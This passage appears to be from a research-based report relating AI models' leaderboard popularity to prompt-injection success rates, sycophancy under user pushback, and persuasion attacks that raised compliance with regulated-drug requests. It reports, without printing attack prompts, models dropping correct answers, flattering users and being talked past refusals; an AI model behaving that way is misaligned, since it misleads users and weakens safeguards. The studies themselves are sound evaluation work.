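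VentureBeat compared several of these cards. OpenAI gives a score for robustness against known attacks, which was 0.963 for GPT-5.5 and 0.998 for the earlier GPT-5.4. Anthropic reports how often an attacker that adapts to the model's behaviour succeeds, and for one of its browser agents the rate was 31.5% per attempt. Google and Meta give no figure in their cards. Anthropic used a much harder test and published an unflattering result, so OpenAI's 0.963 can't be converted into a 3.7% success rate and used to show that its model is eight times safer than Anthropic's.

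Even within one test, the number of attempts matters a great deal. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark beat Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the rates would be

1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The actual rate at a hundred attempts is much lower, so the model must resist some attacks almost every time and fall for others fairly easily, a difference that a single-attempt rate doesn't show. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%. Gemini 3 Pro was easier to hijack than Opus 4.5 even though it ranked higher on the Arena, whereas between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the higher-ranked model was harder to hijack.

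The form of the attack can matter as much as the model. Cisco attacked 15 models with single messages and then with longer conversations. For eight of them, the success rate differed by more than 15 percentage points between the two. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single message and 24.7% of the time in longer conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.1% and 73.4%. The rate for Amazon's Nova Lite was about 35 points lower in longer conversations. Turning on reasoning also cut the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast in longer conversations by about 45 points. A researcher who chose a different test or setting could therefore rank the same models differently by vulnerability and get a different correlation with their Arena scores.

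## Whether models that please users also give way to persuasion

If Arena votes reward models for going along with people, tests of persuasion should show this more clearly than tests of planted instructions, because the user who argues with a model is also the one who votes.

### Praise, pushback and persuasion

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours that harm different people and need different tests. A model may praise the user too much, for example by calling a clumsy poem brilliant. It may drop a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia. Or it may be persuaded to agree to an objectionable request, such as insulting someone after the user claims that an expert has approved it.

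How readily a model praises users' work may not predict how readily it gives up its answers when they object. HUMAINE's small reward for flattery was mostly a reward for praise.

### Dropping a correct answer

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy under Pressure*, tested 19 models on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, the fairly easy ARC-Challenge and the very hard GPQA Diamond. They first asked each question neutrally. If the model got it right, a simulated user then pushed a particular wrong option without offering any evidence, and the researchers counted how often the model switched to it. Eight of the models show the range, with their places on Arena's leaderboard of 22 November 2026:

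| Model | Arena place | Correct answers dropped, easy set | Correct answers dropped, hard set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 8% | 67% |
| o3 | 119 | 0.3% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 152 | 3% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 175 | 1% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 211 | 51% | 97% |
| QwQ-32B | 253 | 2% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 274 | 39% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 354 | 92% | 100% |

Models gave way much more often on the hard questions. GPT-4.1 initially answered only 41% of those correctly, so some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses with little reasoning behind them.

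Most reasoning models resisted persuasion. QwQ-32B dropped 15% of its correct answers on the hard set, while Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size, dropped 95%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size, partly because the larger Qwen2.5-72B dropped more of its correct answers on the easy set than the 32B version did (62% against 15%). But both dropped about 95% on the hard set, so the larger model did clearly worse only on the easy questions.

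### Pushback and Arena rank

Seventeen of the 19 models have a matching or closely related entry on the November leaderboard. The ranking is more than a year newer than the tests, but the models haven't changed, so their order should be roughly right.

Zhang and colleagues combine their results into a resistance rate, the share of the user's wrong suggestions that the model doesn't adopt. This includes cases where the model's first answer was also wrong and the user suggested a different wrong one. On the easy set, the rank correlation between Arena place and resistance is 0.63, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.85. Models higher on the leaderboard tended to resist wrong suggestions more, the opposite of what you would expect if votes mainly rewarded giving way.

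Ability could explain this, because a model that knows the answer has a reason to keep it. These data include a measure of ability, the models' accuracy before any pushback. Accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.77 with Arena place and 0.84 with resistance, so the partial correlation between place and resistance is

(0.63 − 0.77 × 0.84) / √((1 − 0.77²) × (1 − 0.84²)) ≈ −0.05

The relation disappears entirely. On the hard set, the correlation falls from 0.65 to about 0.22 after the adjustment. With 17 models, both adjusted figures are compatible with a moderate relation in either direction. Popular models resist pushback better because they know more, and there is no sign in these results that votes reward or punish giving way apart from that difference in knowledge.

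Ability doesn't explain every case. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than o3 on the hard questions (88% to 81%) and ranks higher on the Arena, yet it gave up 67% of its correct answers, while o3 gave up only 3%.

### Pressure over a longer conversation

Real users often argue over more than one message. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play a user with a fixed background and plan, who sends five messages and adapts to the replies. Of the benchmark's 500 scenarios, 390 are designed to provoke sycophancy and 110 to test empathy.

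In one of the paper's examples, a user who leads a team suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. The model fails if it accepts the accusation because the user insists, but it should accept it if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it.

A second language model judges each conversation. It scores sycophancy separately from "calibrated validation", which means acknowledging what the user feels without exaggerating it or taking over their decisions. A model can therefore tell the team lead that a missed deadline is frustrating without losing marks for sycophancy. The researchers tested eight models, first with an ordinary system prompt and then with one that put accuracy first. Six of them show the pattern:

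| Model | Sycophancy failures, ordinary prompt | Sycophancy failures, accuracy prompt | Empathy failures, ordinary prompt | Empathy failures, accuracy prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 7% | 5% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 22% | 5% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 7% | 1% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 7% | 2% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 3% | 1% | 15% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26% | 1% | 26% | 40% |

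These rates describe hard cases. The researchers built two versions of each scenario, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on only one, they kept that one. About two-thirds of the sycophancy failures under the ordinary prompt were mild, such as one sentence of undeserved praise in an otherwise sound reply.

With the ordinary prompt, models gave way to pressure in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios on average, and praised or blamed someone out of proportion in 16%. Of the failures, 94% came after the first reply. Most Arena conversations end before then, so votes seldom directly reward or punish giving way, although they may still reward a style that tends to accompany it.

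Voters like friendly answers, and warmth might also make a model easier to persuade, but a model doesn't have to be cold to hold its position. GPT-6 Astra gave way about as rarely as Grok 4.6 and almost never failed on empathy. When Pulipaka and colleagues used a third prompt that asked for both firmness and warmth, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64% to 25% and its empathy failures from 5% to 1%. They tuned this prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere, but the result shows that a developer can make a model harder to persuade while keeping much of the warmth voters like.

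Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), cited in Klem and Peters (2026), *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Their experiment bears more directly on the leaderboard question than any comparison of ranks, because they changed the models' manner themselves. A company that trained for votes without checking anything else could produce the same side effect.

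Two of the FIGS models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had nearly equal scores on the November leaderboard (1,502 and 1,498), but their sycophancy failure rates differed by 15 percentage points. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that similar leaderboard scores don't guarantee similar rates of sycophancy.

### Persuading a model to do something objectionable

A model that holds firm on facts might still agree to a request it would normally refuse. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, using seven principles of influence from social psychology. They paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone, so that the extra wording alone couldn't explain a difference. Persuasion raised the model's compliance from 33% to 72%.

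Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025) reports that persuasion raised compliance from 28% to 67% when users asked the model to insult them, and from 38.5% to 76.5% when they asked for help making a regulated drug. The drug request is the better test of safety, since an insult that someone has asked for hurts nobody. Persuasion worked about equally well on both requests.

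A larger study followed. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, ran 126,000 conversations with three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All the requests were for help with making regulated substances. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, with a gain for every principle:

| Principle | Compliance, control prompt | Compliance, persuasive prompt |
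| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment (a milder request first) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others do the same) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority (an expert is asking) | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (praise for the model) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 24% | 31% |

The researchers chose substances that models sometimes helped with and sometimes didn't, so the 35.3% isn't an ordinary compliance rate. That choice makes any effect of persuasion easier to detect, but it also means that the 16-point rise may not apply to more dangerous requests that models nearly always refuse.

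Praise was among the weakest principles, though you might expect it to work especially well if models gave way because they had learned to seek approval. Their reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them. Emotional appeals also did poorly, ranking last in Gray Swan's prompt injection competition. Commitment, the strongest principle, may work for a reason that has little to do with pleasing the user. It places an example of the model answering a similar request earlier in the conversation, and language models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text. But Meincke and colleagues warn that the size of each effect depends heavily on the wording, so the ranking of the principles is weak evidence about the cause.

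Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn these responses from human writing, in which people defer to experts and return favours. They also suggest that training on human feedback reinforces the responses by rewarding cooperative answers. This second suggestion resembles the worry that leaderboards reward models for being exploitable, but the researchers didn't test it. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after feedback training.

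The published averages pool the three models, so they can't show whether the more popular ones were easier to persuade. Separate rates for each model wouldn't help much, because two unrelated rankings of three models match perfectly one time in six.

### Whether the behaviours go together

The 37 behaviours in *Pressure Reveals Character* include sycophancy, resistance to jailbreaks and acceptance of valid corrections. Correlations between pairs of behaviours averaged 0.54 but ranged from −0.26 to 0.94, so the average doesn't show how closely sycophancy is correlated with weakness to jailbreaks.

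Some of the 0.54 reflects ability. The general factor behind the scores has a correlation of 0.72 with Epoch AI's index of models' capabilities, based on 19 of the models. The factor explains 60.2% of the variation in the scores, so a typical behaviour correlates with the factor at √0.602, or about 0.78. If ability affects behaviour only through this factor, a typical behaviour correlates with ability at 0.78 × 0.72, or about 0.56. The correlation between two typical behaviours among equally able models would then be

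(0.54 − 0.56²) / (1 − 0.56²) ≈ 0.33

This rough estimate suggests that a modest link remains. It could exist because companies that train their models carefully against jailbreaks probably also train them against sycophancy.

Twenty-two of the 24 models have an exact or approximate match on the November leaderboard. The rank correlation between Arena place and overall score is about 0.55, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so the more popular models tended to behave better. Ability probably explains much of this too. Some models are far from the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash ranks second of the 22 on the Arena but 13th for behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranks 14th on the Arena and fourth for behaviour.

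Klem and Peters note that even two sycophancy benchmarks, SycEval and ELEPHANT, rank the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on the first and the least on the second. Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments suggest why. SycEval counts any change between a right and a wrong answer after a challenge, even from wrong to right. When they reran it with a stronger grader, nine of the 40 answers it flagged were valid corrections, and another 11 were correct answers that the grader had misread.

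The ELEPHANT sycophancy benchmark partly measures sympathy. Its validation score flagged all 50 replies in a set that opened warmly and then reached the conclusion the evidence supported. Cold replies written to suit the benchmark scored close to the ideal, but more than half failed the FIGS test of empathy. A researcher who compared Arena scores with ELEPHANT's might therefore conclude that voters reward sycophancy when they were only rewarding kindness.

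### Accepting good corrections

A model that never changes its answers resists all persuasion, even by people who are right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Its user objects to 15 of the 20 wrong answers, suggesting the right answer each time, and mistakenly objects to 10 of the correct ones.

- If the model always gives way, it ends with 80 + 15 − 10 = 85 correct answers.
- If it never gives way, it ends with 80.
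- If it accepts 12 of the good corrections and one of the bad ones, it ends with 91.

The user is always wrong in Zhang and colleagues' test, so the model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score and beat the one with 91 correct answers. A high resistance rate is therefore a good sign only if the model also changes its answer when it should.

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal found that training a model only to resist persuasion or only to accept it left the model poor at the other skill. They then used dialogues between models to produce examples of good and bad persuasion, and trained a model on both to prefer changing its answer only when the change was an improvement. This model did best on a mixture of good and bad persuasion.

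Zhang and colleagues' later method, Pressure-Tune, trains a model on artificial dialogues in which the user pushes a wrong answer. Each dialogue comes with reasoning that rejects the suggestion and defends the correct answer. They report that this made models more resistant to pressure without making them less accurate or less responsive to valid corrections. The finding about valid corrections is worth checking on other kinds of question, because a model trained only on bad suggestions could learn to reject everything the user suggests.

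Pulipaka and colleagues say that no training method is yet an established fix for sycophancy, and they cite two 2026 studies in which even carefully filtered training data produced it. Stubbornness seems to be the smaller problem at present, since the judge in their own tests never found a model ignoring good evidence, even with the accuracy prompt. But this part of the benchmark may be too easy. In a separate trial of 55 scenarios in which the user brings new evidence, the model's first answer was often already right, so there was nothing to correct.

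Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters dislike models that wrongly challenge them, so training on votes may discourage stubbornness. It does less to teach models to resist mistaken users, because voters who don't know they are wrong have no reason to reward a model for keeping its correct answer.

### The app and the developer interface

Comparisons with leaderboard rank also depend on which version of a model people use. Most researchers test models through an API, which lets programs send prompts directly. The public mostly uses apps and websites, where the company may add its own instructions, memory and safety filters.

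Klem and Peters sent the same descriptions of personal conflicts to four models through both routes and collected 57,000 responses. They measured sycophancy with ELEPHANT's four scores:

| Model | Sycophantic responses, API | Sycophantic responses, public chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68% | 61% |

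Claude is the least sycophantic of the four models through the API but the second most sycophantic in the public chatbot, while DeepSeek goes from most sycophantic to third. The rank correlation between the two interfaces is zero. With only four models, that could easily be chance, but a researcher could reach opposite conclusions about the same models by choosing a different interface.

Three of ELEPHANT's scores have the weakness that Pulipaka and colleagues identified, so some of the extra sycophancy in the public chatbots may be ordinary politeness. The fourth score is harder to explain by politeness. The model is given the same conflict from each side in separate conversations, and counts as sycophantic if it tells both people that they aren't at fault. ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often in the public chatbot than through the API. DeepSeek did it less often in the chatbot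 (43%) than through the API (82%).

The direction of the difference between the API and ChatGPT can also depend on the behaviour. Klem and Peters describe an earlier study in which Kirgis and colleagues measured open praise in 20-turn conversations. GPT-4o praised users more through the API than in ChatGPT, and GPT-5 praised them about equally in both.

Arena visitors use models on Arena's site, without the instructions a company adds to its app. A company could therefore enter a restrained model on the leaderboard and sell a more flattering chatbot under the same name, or the reverse. To compare popularity with persuadability properly, researchers would need to run pushback and persuasion tests on the version that voters judged, with the same system prompt.
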